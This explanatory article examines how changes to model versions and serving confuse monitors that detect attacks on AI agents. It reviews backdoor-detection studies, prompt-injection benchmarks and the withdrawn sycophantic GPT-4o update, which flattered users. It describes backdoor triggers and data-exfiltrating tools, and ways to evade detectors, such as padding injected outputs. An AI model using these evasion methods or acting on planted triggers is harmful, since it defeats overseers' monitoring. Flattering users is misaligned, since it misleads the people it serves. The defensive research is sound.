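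The update improved results in one pipeline. Chen and colleagues ran both versions in an agent that searched Wikipedia to answer questions needing several facts. The agent was built with LangChain, a software framework for LLM applications. GPT-4's share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In one example, the March version found the right answer but did not write it in the format the agent expected, so the agent returned a parsing error. A monitor that counted such errors would have registered a sharp change even though nothing needed fixing.

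The distinction between behaviour and capability matters more after a monitoring alarm, when somebody has to choose a remedy. Removing the formatting marks raised programming performance above its earlier level, whereas a lost capability would have called for a different model. In slides from that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) wrote that slightly different prompts were needed to elicit GPT-4's capabilities. They also accepted that a change in behaviour can feel much like a loss of capability to users, and that it may break an application built on the API.

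### Two dated versions and a moving alias

The 2023 study compared two dated versions that were both available through OpenAI's API. It shows what happened to a pipeline that called the model by its alias, but it cannot show that a pinned version changed, because it did not follow one version over time. On June 13, 2023, OpenAI announced in *Function calling and other API updates* that the names gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo would switch to the new versions on June 27. Developers who needed more time could specify gpt-4-0314, the March snapshot.

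A pipeline that called gpt-4 would therefore have switched from March behaviour to June behaviour on June 27, while one that called gpt-4-0314 should have been unaffected. In July, OpenAI said that it would not make changes to a pinned model that affected its outputs, and acknowledged that new versions might do worse on some tasks. The study did not test that promise. The switch was not a silent update in Abraham and Bucknall's sense, because OpenAI had named the new version and given the date two weeks ahead. An operator who missed the announcement would still have been surprised, especially because OpenAI described names like gpt-4, which it moved to new versions, as "stable model names".

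Some later papers blur the distinction between a change of model version and a change within one version. *Test Before You Deploy* says the share of directly executable code fell from 52% to 10% "without any version change", although the version had changed from gpt-4-0314 to gpt-4-0613. Chen and colleagues' wording makes this mistake easy to make, because they label the two versions by evaluation time in their tables and refer to the "same" service in their abstract.

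*Test Before You Deploy* also reports a possible silent change. A database function written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day but failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers took this as a hint that Anthropic had changed its infrastructure. It could as easily be noise, because they worked through the web interface, ran each prompt only three to five times, and saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another.

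### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

The best-known withdrawal of a model update involved GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rolled out a new version on Thursday, April 24, and Friday, April 25. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed the problem. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

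OpenAI recognised the sycophancy problem within about three days, but none of its launch tests had measured it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks may have favoured agreeable answers. A monitor that tracked user satisfaction could therefore have shown an improvement.

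A probe set built for the purpose would have given a better signal. It could contain false statements and reckless plans, and the monitor would track how often the model endorsed them. For a support agent, the probes might be unjustified refund requests. If a more agreeable model started granting such requests, the operator would see more refunds in the tool log, as they would after a successful attack.

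OpenAI did not announce the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle. The April 25 entry in its *Model Release Notes* also gave little warning, describing a model that was "more proactive" and better at guiding conversations. Within about six days, the rollout, the new system prompt and the rollback would each have changed the behaviour of a product that depended on the model, so a baseline recorded over the weekend would have been out of date by Wednesday.

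Six weeks later, OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI had intended the update to improve the length of replies, so monitoring only length might have made the change look like a success.

### Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025

Behaviour can also change when a provider does not intend to update the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces several weeks of poor answers from its Claude models to three faults in the systems that ran them. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and did not open an investigation until late that month.

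| Fault | When it affected Anthropic's API | Models | Signal that would have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | From August 5; Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 and completed it by September 16 | Sonnet 4 | Pass rate on a fixed probe set, with results grouped by session |
| Stray characters appeared in replies | August 25 to September 2 | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | Share of replies with characters from an unexpected alphabet, or code with syntax errors |
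| The likeliest next token sometimes disappeared | From late August to September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 | Variation between repeated runs of the same probe |

The first fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long ones. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share. The share peaked at 16% two days later. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to have later ones sent there too. Some customers therefore had repeated problems while others noticed nothing, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

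The early stage would have been hard to detect, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the right servers pass 95% of a set of test questions and the wrong ones pass 75%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall pass rate falls by 0.008 × 20 = 0.16 percentage points. An operator who sent 1,000 test questions a day would have a daily standard error of about 0.7 points, so the fall would be too small to detect in a day's tests. The operator would need about 167,000 questions for the fall to equal three standard errors. If 16% of requests are misrouted, the fall is 3.2 points, or more than four standard errors, and a single day's tests would probably reveal it.

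The second fault was much easier to recognise. A setting on some of Anthropic's servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a question in English might get an answer containing a Thai greeting. A simple count of unexpected characters would have caught this on the first day, and Anthropic has since added such a check to its deployment process. But an operator looking for manipulation might have misread the alarm, because foreign text in a support reply looks a lot like an injected message.

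The third fault affected how the software chose tokens. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks from among the most likely. Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find those tokens, and on one type of chip it sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 masked the problem until engineers removed it the following August, thinking they had fixed the cause. The fault depended on conditions such as how many requests the chip was processing together, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and a single test run might easily have missed the problem.

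Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline users reported, in part because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The company also limits engineers' access to customers' conversations to protect privacy, which made the faults harder to reproduce. It promised to develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

The faults' effects varied by platform. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, while the other two faults affected neither. An operator who suspected a fault could have sent the same probes to Claude on two clouds and compared the answers. On September 12, Anthropic's public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), reported no ongoing issues, but the rollout of the routing fix to Amazon's cloud continued until September 18, so customers had to be careful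 about treating the notice as the end of the problem.

### ChatGPT and Claude Code in 2026

In 2026, providers made more deliberate changes that they later regretted, such as the Claude Fable 5 safeguard that weakened answers without notice to the customer. There were also accidental changes. On January 10, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's reasoning time in ChatGPT under some settings, and unintentionally also shortened it for Extended, a setting for users who want more thorough answers. It fixed the mistake 25 days later, on February 4. Response times on a fixed set of hard questions would have been a good signal of the change, since a model that reasons for less time usually replies sooner.

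OpenAI's release notes list changes to GPT-5.2 on five dates between January 10 and February 10. Most concerned ChatGPT, but the last, an update to the style of GPT-5.2 Instant, also applied to the API. So did a May 28 update to GPT-5.5 Instant that was meant to reduce overly long or bullet-heavy replies. Both entries give a date but no new version name. If a pipeline received the May update, its replies could have become shorter and plainer overnight while the model's name stayed the same.

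The most detailed account from 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes three changes that made its coding agent, Claude Code, worse at different times for different users. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, but not the API. A company might therefore have seen a change if it built its pipeline with the toolkit, but not if it called a Claude model directly.

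The first change, on March 4, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses had made the program seem frozen. Anthropic explained the change inside the product and knew from its own tests that it would make the model slightly less capable. Users objected more than Anthropic expected, and the company reversed the change on April 7. An operator would have seen faster replies that used fewer tokens, both of which look like improvements on a dashboard.

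The second change was meant to save money by deleting the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting reasoning at every turn after that, so the agent had less and less record of why it had done things. It became forgetful and repetitive, and made odd choices of tools. The bug lasted from March 26 to April 10, and Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the cause. Two unrelated experiments had hidden the bug from the company's staff. The deletions also kept invalidating the cache, a store of text the model has already processed, which Anthropic believes is why some users ran through their usage limits unusually fast. The share of input that came from the cache should therefore have fallen, but an average over all sessions would have diluted the drop because the bug affected only sessions that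 had been idle.

On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final reply. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. A broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop on one test for both Opus 4.6 and the new Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20. Anyone who stayed on Opus 4.6 would have been able to detect the edit from reply length. The edit was harder to detect for those who moved to Opus 4.7, released the same day, because the new model was wordier while the new prompt made replies shorter.

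Users noticed the decline before Anthropic's evaluations detected it. InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. An operator could track this by counting how many files an agent reads before its first edit. The sessions were not a fixed test, so a change in the work itself may explain part of the shift, and Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the analysis. Still, the order of tool calls in ordinary session logs pointed to a real problem that Anthropic's own tests had not initially reproduced.

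## Choosing monitoring signals that survive a change of model

Stella Laurenzo could detect a change in Claude Code from her logs because the agent's behavior changed along with the software behind it. An operator looking for attackers wants a signal that changes when somebody hijacks the agent but not when the provider changes the model. No signal does this perfectly, but some do it much better than others.

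### One detector, six models

Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, tested whether a backdoor detector still works when a different model runs the agent. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in an agent and that stays dormant until a trigger appears. Sanna collected 1,198 traces (step-by-step records of an agent's work) from agents running on six models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-5.1. Half the traces contained a simulated attack. In one kind of attack, planted examples taught the agent to gather files and include their contents in its answer whenever a request contained a word such as "confidential". In the other kind, a doctored tool copied whatever it read to a simulated outside address, then returned its normal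 result.

Sanna reduced each trace to 51 numerical features covering timing, the order of steps, tool use, and the data going in and out. For each of six models, Sanna trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on about 160 traces, then tested it on all six models. Accuracy averaged 92.7% on the model a detector was trained on and 49.2% on the others. Half the traces were attacks, so random guessing would score 50%. The best transfer, from GPT-OSS to GPT-5.1, reached 54%.

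### Why timing transferred badly

To find the cause, Sanna calculated each feature's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation across the six models divided by its mean. Sanna called a feature stable if its coefficient was below 0.2 and unstable if it was 0.8 or more.

| Feature group | Features | Stable | In between | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 10 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Order of steps | 15 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
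| Tool use | 12 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Data in and out | 14 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

A decision tree compares features with fixed cut-offs, so it fails when a new model shifts the whole scale. In the doctored-tool attack, the longest step took 12.3 seconds on average, against 4.1 seconds in ordinary traces. A tree might set its cut-off halfway between them, at about 8 seconds. If a new model halved the time for every step, the attacked traces would drop to about 6 seconds and go undetected. A model that took twice as long would bring ordinary traces to about 8 seconds, where they would start to trigger false alarms.

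Timing also depends on the provider's hardware, the network and how busy the servers are. Sanna called all six models through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, and acknowledges that the timing features may reflect those providers' machines as well as the models. This makes timing a worse signal for operators, because it can shift when traffic is heavy even if no model has been updated.

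The order of steps is steadier, probably because the task determines much of it. Any model has to find an account before it can refund the customer. But stable features were too weak to detect the attacks on their own. Two of the steadiest, which measure how much steps depend on earlier results, had a coefficient of variation of 0.000 across six very different models. Features that vary so little between models may not vary much during an attack either.

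The most useful feature also differed from model to model. For Grok it was the average length of a step, for Claude the variety of tool use, and for GPT-5.1 the complexity of data movement. Even these features separated attacked from ordinary traces by at most a third of a standard deviation, so each detector had to combine many weak features, and a combination that worked for one model did not transfer to another.

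An agent's choice of actions also depends on its model. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) shows that a classifier can identify the model behind a browser agent from its actions. Timing was the strongest clue, but when the researchers added five-second delays and retrained the classifier, it relied on features such as where the agent clicked. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) reports that two coding agents can produce the same correct patch while inspecting, editing and testing the code in different ways. A baseline of tool sequences will therefore still shift when the model changes, though probably less than a baseline of response times.

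### Telling the detector which model ran

Sanna's remedy was model-aware detection, which trains one detector on traces from every model and gives it the model's identity as a 52nd feature. This detector was 90.6% accurate, compared with 89.8% for one trained on the same pooled traces without the identity, a difference of about two traces in a test set of roughly 240. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from training on traces from every model. Combining the six single-model detectors by vote gave only 62.8%, because on any given trace five of the six were little better than guessing.

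The 90.6% figure applies only to models whose normal and attack traces the detector was trained on, so it doesn't indicate how the detector would perform on a newly released model. Sanna recommends collecting 200 traces for each model, half of them attacks, and retraining immediately after a major update. For the support agent, that means staging 100 attacks on every new version. The operator must also know which model produced each trace, which is difficult if the provider routes requests without disclosing the model it chose.

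Even then, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. Sanna estimates that with 10,000 sessions a day, 1% of them backdoored, the detector would catch 93 attacks, miss 7 and raise about 703 false alarms.

### MAADBench and the mistakes of five models

A new model also makes different mistakes, which affects any monitor that treats errors as a warning sign. *MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) measured this with escape-room puzzles that a team of agents solves together. The agents choose a puzzle, pick out the real clue from decoys, solve it, read an instrument and combine the results. Software generates each puzzle along with its solution, so it can mark every step automatically. Running 200 rooms on five models under various settings produced 5,200 traces.

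| Steps completed correctly | Choosing a puzzle | Finding the real clue | Combining the results | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 99.8% | 75.8% | 89.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.1% | 97.5% | 60.1% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 46.2% | 64.1% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.9% | 97.2% | 41.5% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.6% | 98.3% | 53.3% | 82.2% |

If an operator moved this system from GPT-5.4 to DeepSeek-R1, planning errors would disappear and errors in finding clues would rise sharply. A monitor with a baseline for each kind of error would raise an alarm about the clues and might well flag them as tampered with. Moving from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 would disturb the baselines much less, because no kind of step changed by more than 12 percentage points.

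Ma and colleagues then tested 25 detectors on 17,180 steps, about a fifth of them faulty. The performance of detectors that were themselves LLMs varied the most depending on which model had produced the steps. The AUC of Google's Gemma 4 31B, with three normal and three faulty examples in its prompt, varied by nearly 0.38. Faults were generally easier to detect in DeepSeek-R1's steps and harder to detect in those of the GPT models.

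Supervised detectors, which learn from labelled examples of normal and faulty steps, were much steadier. The best, a tree-based method called XGBoost, had an overall AUC of 0.88. Detectors that learned only from normal steps, as a baseline monitor does, scored between about 0.42 and 0.70. This is a problem for operators, who usually have plenty of ordinary traffic but few confirmed attacks to train a detector on.

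The supervised detectors performed steadily across models, but this doesn't show that they would keep working after an update. Ma and colleagues trained them on steps from all five models and then tested them on each model separately, so the results only show how evenly a detector handles models already in its training data. They also divided the data by step, so steps from the same session could end up in both the training and test sets, which may have inflated the trained detectors' scores.

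### How much of this applies to an update

Most updates are smaller than the swaps in these experiments. In 28 of Sanna's 30 cross-model pairs, the two models came from different providers, whereas a new snapshot usually has much in common with its predecessor. The 49.2% figure is therefore better treated as a sign of what can happen than as a prediction for a typical update. But some updates do change behavior drastically, as in 2023, when GPT-4's replies to prime-number questions became much shorter.

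The faults also differ from real attacks. Sanna simulated the backdoors and assumed that the attacker did not try to evade the detector. An attacker who knew which features the detector used could imitate normal timing or tool use. MAADBench contains agents' own mistakes, and a detector that reliably finds wrong calculations may often miss a hijacked agent that carries out an attacker's task without mistakes.

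Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *OpenClawBench*. They trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to detect faults such as ignoring an error or acting on weak evidence. It learned from agents running on five models and was then tested on 455 traces from a sixth, gpt-oss-20b. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faults caught, was 0.767. A version that had also trained on the sixth model scored 0.793, so leaving that model out lowered F1 by only 0.026.

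Several differences could explain why this detector transferred and Sanna's did not. It used the text of each step, it was trained on logs from five models instead of one, and software had already converted those logs to a common format. Liu and colleagues held out only one model, and another LLM supplied most of the labels. Still, an operator can easily train a detector on logs from several models and remove formatting quirks from those logs.

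### Which signals catch which attacks

A signal's ability to detect attacks matters as much as its stability, since a signal that never changes is useless. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi et al., 2026) compared three kinds of detector on pipelines with several agents: one used the order of logged events, one used operational measures such as timing, token counts and the number of tools, and one used embeddings of the agents' text. Half the test cases were attacks, so guessing would again score 50%.

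| Accuracy by attack | Order of events | Operational measures | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions injected through the user's input | 57.2% | 71.3% | 81.5% |
| Instructions injected through a web page | 95.9% | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| Poisoned document store | 73.4% | 52.3% | 71.5% |

All three did well on the web-page attack because it was conspicuous: it lured agents into following a series of deceptive links. A hijack that needed only one email would be harder to detect. The poisoned documents changed what the agents wrote but not how much work they did, so operational measures detected them little better than chance.

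Solomon and colleagues trained separate detectors for each underlying model, so these figures don't measure the effect of a model swap. In their tests of pipeline changes, rewording one agent's description raised the false alarm rate only from 25% to 27%, but adding a single new tool raised it to 89%. Similarly, when Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of familiar tools, the AUC of a detector that reads tool sequences fell from 0.936 to 0.674. Randomly hiding a fifth of the tool names during training limited the fall, leaving an AUC of 0.794. A signal that survives a new model can therefore still fail when the operator installs a new tool.

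Length is also a weak signal because an attacker can often control it. In one of Abbasi and colleagues' benchmarks, attacked sessions tended to have shorter tool outputs, and the detectors had learned to rely on this. When the researchers added 1,200 characters of padding to each injected output, one detector's catch rate fell from 77% to 3% and another's from 68% to zero. They did not check whether the padded injections would still fool an agent, but padding takes an attacker almost no effort to try.

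### A ranking of seven signals

None of these experiments compares all the common signals on the same attacks and model changes, so any ranking is partly judgement. In this ranking, 1 is best. "Data flows" means a record of where data came from and went. Sanna's features for data going in and out mostly measure size, so they are closer to a length signal.

| Signal | Steadiness when the model changes | Value against manipulation | What it can catch | What defeats it |
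|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission violations | 1 | 2 | A forbidden tool, recipient or record | Harm done through permitted actions |
| Data flows | 2 | 1 | One customer's record in an email to another | Paraphrased or encoded data |
| Tool sequences | 3 | 3 | Loops, detours and needless lookups | Attacks that change only the text, and new tools |
| Embeddings | 4 | 4 | Altered advice or an unexpected subject | A new model's style |
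| Length | 5 | 6 | Bulk leaks | Padding, or a more talkative model |
| Wording | 6 | 5 | Known attack phrases and sensitive keywords | Rephrasing |
| Timing | 7 | 7 | Attacks that exhaust resources | A faster model or a busy server |

Data flows are a more valuable signal than permission violations because many attacks use only permitted actions. In Aaron Costello's ServiceNow test, the sign of the attack was that data moved from one person's ticket to someone else's inbox.

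The order of the middle rows is the least certain. A new model can phrase the same answer differently, which should change embeddings less than it changes word counts. Sanna's results give some support for ranking wording and length as less stable signals. The count of sensitive keywords and the spread of output sizes were among the least stable features, with coefficients of variation of 0.918 and 0.896.

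Wording is a more dependable signal in text from outside the pipeline, since a new model doesn't change what attackers write. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents under attack, Abbasi and colleagues found five fixed phrases that appeared in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no ordinary ones. But real attackers can use other phrases, and a text classifier trained on a different benchmark did no better than chance on the same sessions.

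For the support agent, the highest-ranked signal is whose data goes into each email and who receives it. The sequence of tool calls comes next, checked against a baseline for the model version that made them. Just after an update, reply length and timing are weak evidence of an attack, but they are easy to collect and sensitive enough to help show that the model has changed.

### Rules that need no baseline

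A rule states what an agent may do, so checking it doesn't require a baseline of what the agent usually does. Suppose the support agent must never send data outside the company, except in a reply to the customer who opened the ticket. A program can enforce this by comparing each email's recipient with the address on the ticket before the email is sent. The result doesn't depend on which model wrote the email, so the check works from the first ticket after an update, when the operator has no record of the new model's behaviour.

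*TraceAegis* extends the idea from single actions to workflows by checking whether stable units of an agent's work meet specific conditions. These conditions remain valid after a model update if they come from company policy, but any derived from past traces are another form of baseline and can go out of date.

An update can still change how often a rule raises an alarm. For instance, a new model might innocently try to copy a colleague into its replies. Each alarm would correctly flag a forbidden action, but it wouldn't prove that anyone had manipulated the agent.

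Rules miss harm that stays within their limits. If an attacker opened the ticket and asked for another customer's record, the recipient rule would let the email through. A second rule could block any email containing another customer's account number, but an exact-match search would miss a number written out in words. If a poisoned help article gave a fraudster's phone number as the company's helpline, the agent could repeat it in a reply that broke neither rule. Sanna's doctored tool would also go undetected, because the agent's log would show an ordinary file read. Detecting it would require a rule on the tool's own network traffic.

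Rules can also be incomplete. Abbasi and colleagues searched tool names for 14 words, such as "send", "delete" and "share", to flag tools that change something. Judged against an AI assistant's labels, the flags were nearly always correct, but they caught only 44% of the cases. An operator should therefore classify each tool individually and block new tools until someone has classified them.

A more flexible check compares each action with the user's request. Meta's AlignmentCheck prompts an LLM with the request and the agent's tool calls to check whether the latest call serves a goal the user did not set. The prompt leaves out the tools' outputs, where injected instructions usually appear. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo sessions from five models, and it reached an AUC of 0.930 without training on any examples from the benchmark. Detectors trained on another benchmark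 scored between 0.47 and 0.52. Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, which may have raised its score.

AlignmentCheck needs no baseline of the pipeline's behaviour, but its false alarm rate depends on the checking model. With Llama 3.3 70B, it flagged 17.3% of ordinary AgentDojo sessions, which would mean about nine false alarms for every true one if 2% of sessions were attacks. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged only 3.8% of those sessions, but 31.3% of sessions without a hijack on the other benchmark. The checking model can also drift, as any LLM judge can. The company would have to supply its own statement of the support agent's job, because the user who wrote the ticket may be the attacker.

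## Pinning model versions and recording what ran

A separate baseline for each model version is useful only if the operator knows which version answered each request. The first step is pinning, or calling a snapshot (a model name that the provider says always refers to one fixed version) instead of an alias. But much of the system can change while the pinned name stays the same, and providers eventually retire their snapshots, so the operator also needs to record what ran on each call.

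### Aliases and snapshots

The alias chat-latest points to the model that OpenAI currently uses in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to the alias on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. An operator who needed 30 days of traffic to build a baseline could have used the August baseline for 32 days before the next update, and the October one for 18. OpenAI recommends other models for production. It confusingly calls chat-latest a "snapshot" in the same entries where it warns of regular updates.

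DeepSeek's ten releases under the name deepseek-chat were about as frequent. According to Abraham and Bucknall, DeepSeek kept the name for backward compatibility, so that customers' software would keep working without edits. That convenience is the main reason to use an alias, and it may be worth having in a pipeline that nobody monitors.

A model's name doesn't always show whether it refers to a snapshot. Many snapshot names include a date, such as OpenAI's gpt-5-2025-08-07, but Anthropic dropped the date with its Claude 4.6 models. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-opus-4-6 is a snapshot, while claude-opus-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated version of that model. The two names have the same form, so an operator has to look up which rule applies.

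Google advises customers to use a "stable" name such as gemini-3.6-flash in production, and says that stable models "usually don't change". But on October 8, 2026, Google deprecated two stable names and began routing requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash and requests for gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash. Google had released Gemini 3.7 Flash only eight weeks earlier. A pipeline that pinned it, as Google advises, would have changed models without an error message.

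Google also offers aliases ending in "latest", which it redirects to each new release. In July 2026, Google promised two weeks' notice by email before redirecting an alias. By October, it promised notice only for breaking changes, which usually means changes that stop existing software from working. Longer replies don't do that, so an operator might get no warning of a change that sets off the monitor.

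On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, customers can set each deployment to upgrade when a new default version becomes available, upgrade when the current version expires, or never upgrade automatically. Microsoft warns that a deployment pinned past its model's retirement date stops accepting requests. For a monitored pipeline, this is arguably better than an automatic upgrade at expiry, because nobody can overlook an outage, but it is tolerable only if the operator has a tested replacement ready.

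### The Silent Updates scorecard

An operator who pins a model relies on the provider's promise, and Abraham and Bucknall's August 2026 scorecard measures how much of that promise outsiders can check. It covers nine companies that serve their own models and seven that host other companies' models. For the nine, it uses 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement and safety evaluations.

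One person did all the scoring, using public documentation and ordinary API access, and recorded a source, date and exact quotation for each score. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies again, so it isn't known how closely two raters would have agreed. When every company scored zero on a question, the researchers looked for counterexamples before accepting the result.

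| What Abraham and Bucknall looked for | Providers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 |
| Documented snapshots that customers can pin | 5 |
| A public list of which snapshot each alias resolves to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way for outsiders to verify that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 |
| Terms that permit benchmarking | 3 |

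All nine providers put some kind of version in their model names, but only five documented a snapshot that customers could pin. Operators should therefore look for a written statement that the name will always refer to the same model, rather than rely on a version number in the name.

A missing snapshot name matters most to anyone who relies on a provider's safety tests. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers gpt-5-2025-08-07. A customer cannot tell from the report whether that snapshot produced the results. Even when a response contains a dated model name, the customer has to trust the provider that the name is accurate.

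The scorecard measures disclosure, so a provider's score isn't evidence of how often it changes its models or whether it does so in secret. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 out of 37 points, yet it updates chat-latest every couple of months.

Six of the nine companies have terms that may restrict benchmarking, which could discourage customers from running their own checks. Cohere prohibits it explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict customers from using their services to build competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall think these clauses could also cover benchmarking. They cite a July 2025 case in which Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and news reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. A software company that tests its own support agent is unlikely to count as a competitor, but it should read the terms before publishing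 any results.

### What a pin does not freeze

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026. Three days later, it fixed a bug in image encoding, the step that converts a picture into numbers the model can process. The bug had made both models worse at understanding images. OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations and retry affected work, but it kept the same model names.

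If the support agent had used GPT-6 Sol to read customers' screenshots of error messages, it might have misread some of them before the fix and searched for the wrong help article. A baseline recorded in those three days would have included the extra searches as normal behaviour, and the number of searches would have fallen on September 25 with no change in the logged model name. Searches on tickets without screenshots should have stayed the same, so comparing the two groups would have helped the operator find the cause. A complete freeze would have been undesirable because it would have preserved the bug.

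Anthropic keeps the weights behind a pinned model ID fixed, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change and occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Some differences have been larger. The serving faults of 2025 affected models whose weights had not changed, and Anthropic altered Claude Fable 5's classifiers twice in the summer of 2026 without changing the model's name.

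Anthropic also tells customers that if a previously stable model ID starts behaving unexpectedly, the most likely cause is an infrastructure update. That may be true across all its customers, but an operator looking for attackers shouldn't close an alarm for that reason alone.

Providers can also add their own monitoring. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checks some agents' work for signs of misalignment while they run, and a check can stop a conversation for review. If the support agent stops partway through a ticket, the cause might be the model, an attacker or OpenAI's monitor.

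### Forced migration and delayed fixes

Pinning postpones a change of model until the provider retires the snapshot. OpenAI and Anthropic (*Model deprecations*) both set a minimum notice period for retirements, though OpenAI reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons. Google's naming rules give a minimum only for preview models.

| Provider | Minimum notice | Example | Calls after that date |
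|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants and image models, and as little as two weeks for previews | GPT-5's August 2025 snapshot: notice on June 11, 2026, shutdown on December 11 | Fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on November 23, 2026, retirement on January 22, 2027 | Fail with a "not found" error |
| Google | Two weeks for previews | Gemini 3.7 Flash: deprecated on October 8, 2026 | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |

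Operators should plan for less time than these figures suggest. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down five GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on January 14, 2027. Three months' notice is half the usual minimum for generally available models, and OpenAI gave no reason for the difference. The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. In August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for the GPT-5 snapshot. By December, it listed GPT-6.1 Sol instead, so a customer who had already tested the first replacement might have wanted to test again.

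Preview models are even riskier. On September 17, 2026, Google released a new version of its Antigravity agent and gave users 18 days, until October 5, to switch. The new version changed the built-in tools. For example, "list_files" became "list_dir", and the agent now edited files by replacing ranges of lines instead of rewriting them in full. A monitor that compared tool names with an old baseline would have flagged almost every session.

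A model can also stop working before its published shutdown date. In July 2026, customers reported in the Google developer forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date* that calls to the model were failing, months before its listed shutdown in October. Several had lost service completely. Access soon returned, and one user suspected that Google had disabled the wrong model.

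The same model can have different retirement dates on different platforms. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's cloud service Bedrock listed it until September 10, as Abraham and Bucknall found. For models launched on Bedrock since September 7, 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of six months or 45 days, depending on the model. For older models, *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* warns that customers may lose access to a model awaiting retirement if they don't use it for 15 days. An operator who keeps an old model only for comparison should call it every week or so.

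Model retirement also limits what an operator can investigate later. OpenAI shut down gpt-4-0314, the March version in Chen and colleagues' 2023 study, on March 26, 2026, and scheduled the June version's shutdown for October 23. Ordinary customers can no longer repeat the study's comparison. Similarly, an operator who discovers a possible attack a year later may be unable to replay the tickets on the model that answered them. It is worth running any replays that might be needed, and saving the outputs, before the shutdown date. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for continued access, but that is presumably too expensive for most support desks.

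Teams can automate some of this work. OpenAI includes an optional shutdown date in its API's list of models, so a program can check for that date every day. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model and API key, which helps them find a forgotten script that still calls an old version. Microsoft recommends giving every production application a named model owner, a written upgrade policy and a retirement tracker.

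A pinned pipeline also goes without any improvements in a newer model, such as better resistance to prompt injection, until it migrates. Pinning helps attackers too, because a ticket that hijacks the agent this week will probably still work next month. However, it also protects the pipeline from bad updates, like the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

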